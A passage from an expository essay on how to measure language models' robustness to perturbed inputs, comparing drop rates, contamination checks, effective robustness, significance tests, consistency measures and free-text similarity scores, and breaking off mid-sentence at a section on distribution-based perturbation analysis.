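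Suppose Model A can answer 70% of questions of a certain kind, however they are worded, and has also memorised the answers to another 20% of the questions in one published test. It scores 90% on the published wording and 70% on a paraphrase that breaks the match with the memorised text. The PDR is 0.22, as before, but the model isn't fragile on new questions. The 70% is the accurate measure of its ability, because memorisation inflated the 90%.

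The inflation can be large. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, beat models with 65 billion on most tasks after being deliberately trained on leaked test material. Training on material related to MMLU also lowered scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics, so the higher scores did not show greater general ability.

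In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) use the drop to detect overfitting, with a method they call C-BOD. They had other language models rephrase the questions in MMLU, left the answer options unchanged, and tested 27 open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on both versions. If a model did significantly better on the original wording, they flagged it as overfitted, meaning that it relied on the benchmark's particular phrasing. A model can rely on phrasing without having memorised any individual question.

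| Model that rephrased the questions | Models with a noticeable drop | Average drop, all models | Average drop, models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 of 27 | 2.15% | 2.75% |
| DeepSeek 3 | 20 of 27 | 1.87% | 2.78% |

In the paper's abstract, Cohen-Inger and colleagues report an average drop of 2.75%, which excludes models without a significant change. In an older abstract that is still online, they gave 2.15% and a count of 26 models, so citations of the work don't always agree.

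These drops are small, and overfitting is only one possible cause. The rephrasing included synonyms, reordered sentences and added distracting phrases, all of which could lower the score of a model that had never seen MMLU. Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked the quality of the new versions with a similarity score, a second model and a manual audit of about a fifth of the questions. They corrected the 1–2% of rephrasings that the second model flagged as faulty. Those checks make it less likely that the rephrasing changed a question's meaning, but they don't distinguish a model that has overfitted from one that is sensitive to wording in general.

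Larger models tended to drop more. The fitted curve for the Claude version predicts a drop of about 1.3% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.3% for one with 27 billion. Cohen-Inger and colleagues suggest that larger models depend more on the benchmark's phrasing, which is plausible, since larger models also memorise more of their training text. But they also note that weak models have less room to decline. A small model that scores 30% on a four-option test is only five points above random guessing, so its score would look stable even if the rephrasing removed most of that advantage.

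Cohen-Inger and colleagues also included a second benchmark, GPQA, because its complicated and less common question structures make contamination less likely, and they found similar trends. These results fit general sensitivity to wording at least as well as they fit memorisation, but they don't rule out memorisation, because GPQA is public too.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) supports the contamination reading more directly, reporting that sensitivity to rewording correlates with the level of contamination. It recommends testing reworded questions on a benchmark that developers have never had access to. If a model's score drops on reworded public questions but not on reworded private ones, contamination is the likely explanation. If it drops equally on both, the model is probably just fragile.

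Memorisation can also hide fragility. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may still produce a memorised answer when its instruction is damaged. A contaminated model might therefore have a high PDR under paraphrasing, which makes the question harder to recognise, and a low one under a few typos, which leave it recognisable. Without some check for contamination, it is unclear whether the model's PDR is too high or too low.

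### Comparing the drop with what is normal

If models with high clean scores usually lose more points, or fewer, then a fair test should take this into account. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure called effective robustness:

Effective robustness = accuracy after the change − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

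To make the prediction, they plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary image classifiers on a standard test against their accuracy on a different set of photographs, rescaled the axes, and fitted a line. The line fitted almost perfectly for one new set that was collected in the same way as the original. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it does better on the new photographs than expected from its accuracy on the standard test.

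The effective robustness of Models A and B depends on which other models are used to fit the line. Suppose that ordinary models with 90% clean accuracy usually fall to 74%, and those with 50% fall to 36%. Model A is then 4 points below the prediction and Model B is 4 points above it. With a different group of models, the usual scores might be 66% and 43%, which would put Model A 4 points above the prediction and Model B 3 points below it. A tester who has only these two models therefore can't calculate their effective robustness.

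Effective robustness also has to be read alongside actual accuracy. On a test using neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to withstand deliberately misleading images beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points, yet they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the models they derived from. The training had lowered their accuracy on clean images, and with it the prediction, by more than it had lowered their accuracy on the difficult frames. Taori and colleagues therefore call an intervention useful only if it improves both measures.

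Applying the idea to text models means testing many of them on the same perturbations, which is expensive but feasible. Contamination is harder to deal with. If Model A's 90% is partly memorised, the inflated clean score will make the line predict too high a perturbed score, and the model will appear to fall short. Effective robustness corrects for the usual relation between the two scores, so it needs the clean score to measure the same thing for every model.

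### Allowing for a harder test

A score may also fall because the new test is harder for every model. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) describes a thought experiment in which a language model trained on one domain, or kind of text, scores 90 there and 75 on each of two others. Say the model was trained on book reviews and tested on reviews of airlines and kitchen appliances. Its score drops 15 points both times. But suppose a model trained on airline reviews would score 80 on them, and one trained on appliance reviews would score only 70 on those. The book-trained model is then 5 points worse than the specialist on airlines but 5 points better on appliances, where it is hard to say that it failed to adapt.

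Calderon and colleagues call the ordinary loss the source drop and the gap to the specialist the target drop:

Source drop = score at home − score on the new domain

Target drop = score of a model trained on the new domain − score on the new domain

The two drops differ by how much harder the new domain is. For airlines, 15 = 5 + 10, and for appliances, 15 = −5 + 20. The two drops are equal when averaged over every pair of domains in both directions, because each domain is the home domain as often as it is the new one. A perturbation test only goes from clean to perturbed, so the added difficulty doesn't cancel out.

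The study covered seven tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts between domains. A large source drop often reflected a harder domain, and in many cases one of the two drops was positive and the other negative. Calderon and colleagues also concluded that tests built from especially difficult examples tend to exaggerate how badly models cope with new domains.

Training a second large language model on misspelt text just to interpret a typo test is impractical. Changing the worked examples in the prompt takes less compute, and Calderon and colleagues used this method for domains. Suppose Model A scores 70% on misspelt questions when the examples in its prompt are clean, and 78% when the examples also contain typos. The source drop is 20 points and the target drop is 8, so the other 12 points are due to the greater difficulty of misspelt text.

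If people handle the misspelt questions easily, the 12 points reflect a weakness in how the model reads text. The target drop compares the model with another version of itself, so it can miss a weakness that both versions share. The target drop is most useful to a developer deciding whether more training on misspelt text would help, but a user who types badly still faces the full 20-point drop.

### What Cohen's h and significance tests can settle

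Cohen's h solves two of the PDR's technical problems. It is defined for every pair of scores, including a clean score of zero, and it gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 the same size as a fall from 0.8 to 0.1. Its conventional thresholds for small, medium and large changes come from behavioural research and are unrelated to how much harm a wrong answer does.

Because Cohen's h uses a stretched scale, equal losses count differently depending on where they start. A fall from 100% to 80% counts as more than twice as large as one from 80% to 60%. Accuracy would have to fall from 80% to about 36% to match the first drop. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to detect a change, but a user who gets 20 more wrong answers in every 100 is equally badly off whether accuracy started at 100% or 80%.

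Using h does not correct for guessing either. Under the even-guessing assumption, Model A answered 87% of the questions without guessing before perturbation and 60% after it, while Model B went from 33% to 20%. Those figures give an h of 0.62 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B, so B still looks more robust, even though A looks more robust on the corrected PDR. Testers who agreed on how to treat guesses would therefore still have to choose between h and PDR.

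Ackerman and colleagues apply h to each question and its variants, then average the results, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for Models A and B. For questions that a model originally got right, h and the PDR are almost interchangeable (the correlation is about 0.995). In practice, they differ mainly on the questions it originally got wrong. Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets with typos, changes of case, paraphrases and irrelevant passages, and the average change was negligible in all but one of the 21 model-dataset combinations. The average absolute change was larger, since performance improved on some questions and got worse on others.

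A significance test has a narrower purpose, which is to find out whether a drop could be due to chance. C-BOD uses McNemar's test, which compares the two answers to each question. Let b be the number of questions that the model got right only in the original wording, and c the number that it got right only after perturbation. The test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

The formula excludes questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times, because they give no evidence of a change in either direction. A value above 3.84 is significant by the usual standard. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* uses the same kind of test to decide whether a model has degraded, and argues that comparing scores sample by sample is the crucial step.

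Suppose that on a 100-question test Model A has b = 23 and c = 3, and Model B has b = 20 and c = 10, matching their losses of 20 and 10 points. Then χ² is 15.4 for Model A and 3.3 for Model B, so only Model A's decline is significant. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the values would be 154 and 33, and both declines would be significant. Model B would be no less robust than before, but there would be more evidence of its decline.

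On a large benchmark, even a slight decline can be statistically significant. On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, a model with b = 575 and c = 425 would lose about one percentage point, and its χ² would be 22.5. The number of models with significant drops therefore depends partly on the size of the benchmark. Separate significance tests on two models also can't establish which one declined more. To establish that, the tester has to compare the change in Model A with the change in Model B on the same questions and test the difference between them.

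### The case for keeping the drop rate

Defenders of the drop rate can reply that most of these objections concern its misuse, since nobody should choose a model by PDR alone. Perturbed accuracy is also flawed because it mixes sensitivity to the perturbation with general skill. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust because it lost 5 points rather than 14, even though the second is one point more accurate after the change. A developer trying to reduce a model's sensitivity would miss the difference in drops by looking only at 75% and 76%.

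When a paper reports the PDR beside clean accuracy, readers can calculate the perturbed accuracy, which for Model A is 90% × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 70%. Model B can then be slightly less sensitive than Model A and much less useful without contradiction. Ackerman and colleagues explicitly accept such combinations. On a set of factual questions, Flan-T5-XXL scored 13% both before and after perturbation, while Llama 3-70B fell from 37% to 33%. Flan-T5-XXL's average score was more stable, but few people would prefer its answers.

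This reply deals well with the complaint that the PDR favours weak models, since readers can at least see when a clean score is very low. It deals less well with contamination, since a 90% score achieved through memorisation looks the same as one achieved without it. A drop rate also isolates sensitivity only if equally sensitive models lose equal shares of their scores. If a perturbation instead lowered every model's accuracy by 10 points, a model with 90% clean accuracy would have a PDR of 0.11 and one with 20% would have a PDR of 0.50. The PDR would then reflect skill as well as sensitivity, as perturbed accuracy does, but it would fall as skill increased, whereas perturbed accuracy would rise.

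The drop rate is safest for comparing models whose clean scores are nearly equal, such as two versions of the same model before and after extra training. If the clean scores are identical, all five measures in the table at the start of this section rank the models the same way. The measures can disagree when the clean scores differ, so that is when a reader most needs to know why the tester chose a particular measure.

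## Should a robust model keep the right answer or the same answer?

A PDR of 0 doesn't mean that perturbation changed nothing. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before perturbation and 80 after it, but not the same 80:

| | Right after perturbation | Wrong after perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before perturbation | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong before perturbation | 15 | 5 |

The model lost 15 right answers and gained 15 others. Its score stayed at 80%, yet 30 of the 100 questions changed status. To see why the average hides this, split each score into its parts:

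Clean accuracy = share right both times + share lost

Perturbed accuracy = share right both times + share gained

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

Drop = share lost − share gained

The share of questions that changed status is the share lost plus the share gained, while the drop in accuracy is the share lost minus the share gained, so the drop only limits the share that changed to a range. If accuracy is 80% before and after, anything from 0 to 40% of the questions may have changed status. The range is 20% to 40% for Model A, which falls from 90% to 70%, and 10% to 90% for Model B, which falls from 50% to 40%. In the earlier significance test, Model A lost 23 questions and gained 3, while Model B lost 20 and gained 10. Model B had the smaller drop, but more of its questions changed status (30 against 26).

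Even the count of 30 may miss some changes, since the model may have switched between wrong options on the five questions it got wrong both times. The count may also overstate the effect of the perturbation, because some answers might have changed between two runs of the same question.

### Three definitions of an error

Whether a changed answer is an error depends on what the tester compares it with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the research on deliberate attacks. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one, h the model's answer and c the true answer:

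| Definition | The altered input is an error if | The new answer differs from |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the model's own earlier answer |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the right answer to the original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the right answer to the altered input |

Take a model that labels film reviews, and change "The film was good" to "The film was not good". The true label goes from positive to negative, so this edit isn't a perturbation in the usual sense. That makes it a good test of the definitions, because they disagree about every possible pair of answers:

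| Model's answers, before and after "not" | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | Error | Error | No error |
| Positive, then positive | No error | No error | Error |
| Negative, then negative | No error | Error | No error |
| Negative, then positive | Error | No error | Error |

The model in the top row is right about both sentences, but it makes an error under two of the three definitions. The model in the second row ignores the word "not", but it makes an error only under the error-region definition. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the new sentence is a damaged copy of the old one, so the correct label is still the old one. That is sensible for a misspelling, where the tester wants to know whether the model can recover what the writer meant, but not for a deliberate "not".

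A typo such as "The flim was good" leaves the true label positive, so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions always agree. Prediction change differs from them if the model was wrong about the original. A model that answers "negative" both times is consistent but wrong, and one that switches from "negative" to "positive" counts as unstable even though its new answer is right. All three definitions coincide if the model was right about the original and the alteration left the true answer unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both assumptions are reasonable in some settings, such as images that look the same to a person, but not in general.

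They recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the altered input is misclassified. A model that is right about every possible input can't fail under this definition, but may fail often under the other two, as the top row of the table shows.

The gap between the definitions can be large. Diochnos and colleagues studied simple rules that answer "yes" only if several features are all present, and measured robustness as the average number of changes needed to produce an error. Suppose a message is spam whenever it contains both "free" and "prize", but a filter has learned a rule that requires those two words and 18 others. If each word has an even chance of appearing, a typical message lacks 10 of the 20, so it takes about 10 changes to alter the filter's answer. But the same message lacks only one of "free" and "prize". Adding that word usually creates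 real spam, which the filter lets through, so about one change is enough to make its answer wrong. The filter therefore looks about ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition, because its rule requires so many extra words.

### The model that always answers "B"

A model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question is perfectly consistent but useless. Critics of defining robustness as consistency see this as a decisive counterexample. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) accepts it as a consequence of its first postulate, which holds that robustness and accuracy are separate properties and that a classifier that always gives the same answer is maximally robust. The paper claims only that a tester should be able to tell the two properties apart, not that they conflict.

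The same objection applies to the drop rate. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, the constant model scores 25% before and after a typo, so its PDR is also 0. Reordering the options is harder to judge. The model still answers "B", but "B" now labels a different option, so whether the answer stayed the same depends on whether the tester compares the letters or the content of the options.

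Tibo and colleagues connect stability to accuracy with a simple bound. Let α be the model's clean accuracy, δ the share of answers that change under random perturbation, and ε the share of perturbations that accidentally change the true answer. Then:

Perturbed accuracy ≥ α − δ − ε

A right answer stays right as long as neither the model's answer nor the true answer changes. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and changes 8% of its answers, on a test where 1% of the perturbations mistakenly change the true answer, it must score at least 81% on the perturbed questions. The bound for the constant model is 25%, which is exactly its score. Perfect stability therefore preserves the accuracy a model already has, and is worth little if that accuracy is low.

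The bound can also be very loose because it treats every changed answer as a loss. For the model at the start of this section, at least 30% of the answers changed, so the formula's lower bound on perturbed accuracy is at most 50%, but the model scored 80%.

### When resisting change becomes a fault

The constant model is an extreme case, but ordinary classifiers can also ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two kinds of failure. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when a human judge's would not. It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when the judge's would change, as when the review model overlooks "not".

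To demonstrate the fault, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that they could run backwards. It turns an image into a long list of numbers without losing any information, then uses only some of them to choose a label. They combined the used numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse to make a new image. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels as it gave the first. They could replace the content of almost any image in this way.

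The classifier got 29.5% of the standard test images wrong, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for four widely used designs, so the failure wasn't simply a result of poor accuracy. A different method produced the same failure in an ordinary network that can't run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards finding enough clues to predict the label but doesn't encourage using the rest.

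Training a model to resist small changes can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand all changes up to a fixed size were more likely to miss changes in the true label than classifiers without this training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked models that were mathematically proven to keep the same answer under any change below a certain size. They found changes below that size that led human labellers to assign the image to a different class. The proofs held, so the models kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

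The trouble comes from defining the perturbation set by distance, and it is easy to reproduce in text. Three keystrokes turn "The film was good" into "The film wasn't good", so a model that gives the same label to every string within three keystrokes of the original must get one of these sentences wrong. In the pencil problem, changing 4 boxes to 5 takes one keystroke and changes the right answer. The experiments used images, so they don't measure how often language models become too invariant when developers train them to resist typos. They do show that a test with only harmless changes can't detect the problem. The test also needs some edits that change the right answer, with the model scored against the new one.

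### Testing without an answer key

The error-region definition needs the true answer to every altered input, which is often unavailable. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) describe this as a particularly bad case of what software engineers call the oracle problem, because people build machine learning systems to answer questions that nobody has answered yet. Some engineers have called these systems "non-testable" for this reason.

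Consistency can be measured without knowing the right answers. An insurance company may not know the right category for thousands of new claims, but it can paraphrase each one and compare the model's answers for the two versions. If both versions have the same single right answer and the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong. If the answers differ for 30 claims out of 100, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, an average error rate of at least 15%. The company can also send those 30 claims to a human.

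Such a test can expose right answers that depend on lucky wording, which an accuracy score on the original wording would count as successes. Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, since the model may have made the same mistake twice. Consistency tests are therefore better for finding errors than for certifying that a model is robust.

Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, propose a more refined measure that doesn't need labels either. They object that accuracy-based scores were designed to assess performance and have no theoretical justification as measures of robustness. Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares the probabilities that a classifier gives to all the possible labels before and after the input changes. A simplified calculation multiplies the two probabilities for each label and adds the results:

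Agreement = Σ p(label | original) × p(label | altered)

Suppose a review model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 both before and after a typo is added. The agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the probability instead falls to 0.6 after the typo, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The model still chooses "positive", so a count of changed answers would miss the loss of confidence. But this calculation also gives higher scores to more confident models. A model that is split evenly between the two labels both times scores 0.5, although nothing changed, while one that is certain of the same wrong label both times scores 1.

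Carvalho and colleagues tested their metric on image classifiers, under deliberate attacks and under shifts to new kinds of images, and report that it separated models more clearly than accuracy-based metrics did. This helps rank models by stability, but stability may be the wrong property to rank, and without labels the metric can't distinguish a steady right answer from a steady wrong one. It is also harder to apply to commercial language models, because some providers don't reveal the models' probabilities.

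### How much of the variation comes from wording

A tester who does have an answer key can use several versions of each question to separate hard questions from unstable answers. *Brittlebench*, whose drops appeared earlier, does this by splitting up the variance of the model's results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

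Romanou and colleagues call the variance between questions item difficulty. They take the share of each question's versions that the model answers correctly and measure how much that share varies across questions. The other term, prompt sensitivity, measures how much the result varies between versions of the same question. If a model gets a share p of the versions right, this variance is p × (1 − p). It is 0 if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and is highest, at 0.25, if it gets half of them right.

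Consider again the model that scored 80% twice. It got 65 questions right both times, 30 right once and 5 wrong both times:

- Prompt sensitivity is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075.
- Total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.
- Item difficulty is the remainder, 0.085.

The brittleness score is the share of the total variance due to prompt sensitivity, here 0.075 ÷ 0.16, or 47%, whereas the PDR for the same answers was 0. Romanou and colleagues calculate a single score for a model by adding up the variances from all the benchmarks before dividing.

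Prompt sensitivity made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models. The share was similar for the 70-billion-parameter Llama models and for much smaller ones such as Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B. For the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, total variance was smaller, and prompt sensitivity made up more than about a quarter of it.

A brittleness score also depends on its denominator, the total variance, which changes with average accuracy. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 right under one of two wordings and wrong under the other, and their average accuracies are 90% and 60%. Prompt sensitivity, the variance due to wording, is 0.025 for both, but the total variance is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other. Their brittleness scores are therefore 28% and 10%, so the more accurate model looks nearly three times as brittle even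 though the wording affected the same number of questions for both. Publishing prompt sensitivity alongside the brittleness score would avoid this confusion.

Prompt sensitivity accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are about equally competent on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing is another possible cause, especially on GPQA, which is very difficult. A model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option each time the wording changes, which would count as prompt sensitivity.

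All of these scores use a single run for each version of a question. Suppose a model gets a question right in half of its runs, whatever the wording. With one run per version, it will answer about half of the versions correctly, and all of this variation will look like an effect of the wording. Repeated runs of each version would show that the wording made no difference. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their prompt share as an upper bound on the variation that perturbations cause. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model pick the most probable token each time, and assumed that any remaining randomness was small. Checking that assumption would take many more runs, in addition to the more than 1,800 they already needed.

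The upper bound applies only to changes between right and wrong answers. A model's overall sensitivity could exceed it, because the score leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another and changes in confidence or reasoning quality. The score also depends on the choice of perturbations, and a harsher set would raise every model's prompt share. The scores can be used to compare models tested on the same set, but they aren't fixed properties of a model.

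### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

Consistency and the drop rate both assume that the perturbation left the right answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues consider a perturbed question to have kept its meaning if the expected answer is the same and the information needed to reach it is still there, even if the style or spelling is different. They also prevented the typo program from altering equations.

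The model judge checked 2,400 altered questions, and three experts examined up to 840 questions of the same kinds. The experts first decided whether crucial information had changed, then classified any fault as a problem with logic, mathematical notation or scientific terms. They agreed with one another in 89% of cases, and the model's judgments matched theirs in 94%. The five faults found by the model included a split in the phrase "greater than" and a missing "of" that made a quantity ambiguous.

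Five faults in 2,400 is an ε of about 0.2% in the bound from Tibo and colleagues, so the faults could explain only about 0.2 percentage points of an average drop. But they were confined to two benchmarks and two kinds of change, so the rate for one combination of benchmark and change could be as high as 4%.

The experts rated the quality of GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to check that the experts would use the bottom of the scale. But a good paraphrase can make a question easier. Some models scored higher on the reworded questions, and the researchers suggest this may be because GPT-4o standardised the language.

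They also measured how similar each original was to its altered version, leaving out the paraphrases. For this they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar two texts are. The average similarity was 0.962 out of 1. This is weaker evidence than the experts' judgments, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but keeps nearly all its words, so that pair may also score high.

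The experts and the model judge saw each altered question next to its original. This helped them spot missing information, but it also made badly misspelt sentences much easier to read than they are for a model that receives only the misspelt version. A stricter check would give people only the altered questions and count how many they could still answer.

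## How can change be measured when the output is free text?

Labels are easy to compare. If a review model answers "positive" before a typo and "negative" after it, its answer changed. Two pieces of free text are rarely identical, so the tester has to decide which differences matter. Suppose a medical assistant writes "The patient should take two tablets every morning", and two perturbed versions of the question produce these answers:

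| Answer after perturbation | Same advice? | ROUGE-L | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After waking up, have two of the pills each day. | Yes | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| The patient should take ten tablets every morning. | No | 0.88 | 0.13 |

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. A common version divides twice the length of that series by the total number of words in the two texts. The dangerous answer shares seven words with the original, which gives 14/16 = 0.88. The harmless answer shares only "two" in the right order, which gives 2/18 = 0.11. The edit rate is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided here by the length of the longer text. By both measures, the harmless answer is a large change and the overdose is a small one.

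### Measures from machine translation

Translation researchers met this problem early, and they had the advantage of test sets with reference translations. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, wanted to know when a worse translation was the model's fault. If an edit changes what a French sentence means, a good model should translate it differently. They therefore scored the damage on both sides:

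Relative loss = (clean quality − perturbed quality) ÷ clean quality, or 0 if quality rose

Success of the attack = source similarity + relative loss

Quality is the translation's similarity to the reference, and the relative loss in quality is the PDR with every improvement counted as 0. Source similarity compares the French sentence before and after the edit. If source similarity and relative loss add up to more than 1, the translation lost more similarity than the source did.

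The source term can reverse a comparison. Michel and colleagues changed up to three words per sentence, either replacing them with any word that confused the model or only swapping letters inside them. For one French-English model, free replacement caused a larger relative loss than letter swaps (0.25 against 0.22) but left the source less similar to the original (0.73 against 0.87). Adding loss and similarity gives 0.98 for free replacement and 1.09 for letter swaps, so letter swaps rank as more damaging once the change to the source is counted. In one case, free replacement turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into a sentence beginning with "construisant" ("building"), from which no translator could be expected to recover the "why".

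The measured change depends on the similarity score, however. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate how close pairs of sentences were in meaning and compared the ratings with three automatic scores. The best was chrF, which counts the short sequences of characters that two texts share and so gives partial credit for a misspelt word. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU. Even chrF can miss the loss of an important fact. After two typos in a French sentence, a model's translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The month had disappeared, but the relative loss was 0, perhaps because the reference also began with "This is". Michel and colleagues list this as an unsuccessful attack.

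Adding the two terms also gives a point of source similarity the same weight as a point of relative loss, which is hard to justify. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single number is needed.

Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, also reported two numbers, but both concern the output:

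ROBUST = perturbed quality ÷ clean quality

CONSIS = similarity between the clean translation and the perturbed translation

ROBUST equals 1 − PDR and requires a reference translation. CONSIS doesn't require one, because it compares the model's translations of the original and altered sentences with each other, using BLEU in both directions. In one example, a single wrong letter in a Finnish sentence changed the translation from "It certainly seems very likely." to "It will probably darken quite probably.", which is a failure by either measure.

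Niu and colleagues then misspelt about one word in ten. An English-German model with ordinary training kept 74% of its BLEU score, while one trained on the same words split into tokens in varied ways kept 84%. The two models had almost equal scores on clean text. CONSIS ranked them the same way, at 61 and 71 out of 100. Across different amounts of noise, the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair, so Niu and colleagues suggest using CONSIS when there are no reference translations.

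Consistency can't stand in for robustness when comparing language pairs. With misspelt input, one English-Japanese model kept 91% of its quality with a CONSIS of 63, while a French-English model kept only 83% with a CONSIS of 73. A consistency score of 70 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of quality. Niu and colleagues note that consistency is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, since a good translation can take many forms. But it is sufficient only if the two outputs mean the same thing, and a high score doesn't guarantee that. In a translation several hundred words long, a change from two tablets to ten would barely lower the BLEU score.

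Both measures also need a clean version of every input, and real messages don't have one. Niu and colleagues could therefore report only BLEU on online comments and restaurant reviews that contained their writers' own mistakes. The training method that had looked so helpful did not consistently improve those scores.

### Three scores for one summary

Recent work on longer texts still relies on similar measures. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (May 2026) tests models that summarise news and biomedical articles, after adding typos to the articles, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the text. It reports three scores:

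- The PDR uses each summary's ROUGE-L score against a reference summary. It can penalise a good summary for using different words, and it can stay at 0 when the two summaries have little in common but overlap equally with the reference.
- Self-BERTScore compares the model's clean and perturbed summaries. A second language model represents each token as a list of numbers that reflects its context, and a program matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. This gives credit for synonyms, but one wrong number in a long summary may hardly affect the average. The study reports 1 minus the score, so 0 means no change.
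- The edit rate counts changed words and ignores their meaning.

Neither self-BERTScore nor the edit rate takes account of whether either summary is correct.

The three scores can disagree completely. The study trained the same model, T5-base, with two methods for improving robustness: SMART, which is older, and its own method, S²R². These are the results for biomedical articles with typos:

| Training method | PDR, ignoring its sign | 1 − self-BERTScore | Edit rate |
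|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| S²R² | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The SMART model is about six times as robust as the S²R² model by PDR, but the S²R² model is five times as robust by self-BERTScore. The paper suggests that the S²R² model's high PDR may partly reflect valid rewording, but this fits badly with an edit rate of 0.08, since rewording a summary changes many more words than that. Edits to 8% of the words could remove a third of the overlap with the references if the clean summaries shared only a quarter of their words with them and nearly all the edits changed shared words.

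Another possibility is that ROUGE-L rose. The paper's formula gives a negative PDR for an improvement, but its results table omits the signs. The signs also seem to matter for one of its main claims. For news summaries by another model, the table gives S²R² PDRs of 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057 for the three perturbations, and an average of 0.0012. Those numbers average 0.0026 as printed, and 0.0012 only if the two smaller values are negative, so that gains cancel losses. The paper claims an 81% reduction compared with SMART, but the reduction would be about 60% if every change were counted by its size, regardless of sign.

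As for where a summary breaks, the paper argues that the damage is concentrated in a few places, such as a name, a number, a causal relation or the conclusion. S²R² therefore splits the text into segments at punctuation marks, matches segments under the clean and perturbed inputs, and measures how far each one has drifted:

Drift between two segments = 1 − cosine similarity of their representations

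Each segment's representation is the average of the model's internal numbers for its tokens, and the cosine similarity of two representations is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Training penalises the average drift and adds a further penalty for the segments that drift most. If three segments drift by 0.02 and a fourth by 0.50, the average is 0.14, so a single score for the whole text would understate how far the fourth segment drifted.

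The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the drift by type of segment, so it doesn't measure how often names, numbers or conclusions go wrong. During training, S²R² also compares the model's internal representations while feeding it the same reference summary both times, which doesn't locate errors in summaries the model writes freely. The good results on unfamiliar datasets support the idea only indirectly, because S²R² also limits how far training can move the model, and the paper leaves testing the two components separately to future work. If a segment is too large, such as a whole sentence about dosage, averaging its tokens may also hide the change from two to ten.

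### How much would the text change anyway?

In all these comparisons, a tester can mistake chance for sensitivity, because the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs. Suppose the answers to a clean question and a misspelt version have an average similarity of 0.80. If repeated answers to the clean question have an average similarity of 0.81 to each other, little of the difference can be attributed to the typo. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but it also limits the test to one answer per prompt and doesn't show how a product behaves at a higher temperature.

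Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, turned the comparison with repetition into a statistical test called distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA). With 20 answers per prompt, it works like this:

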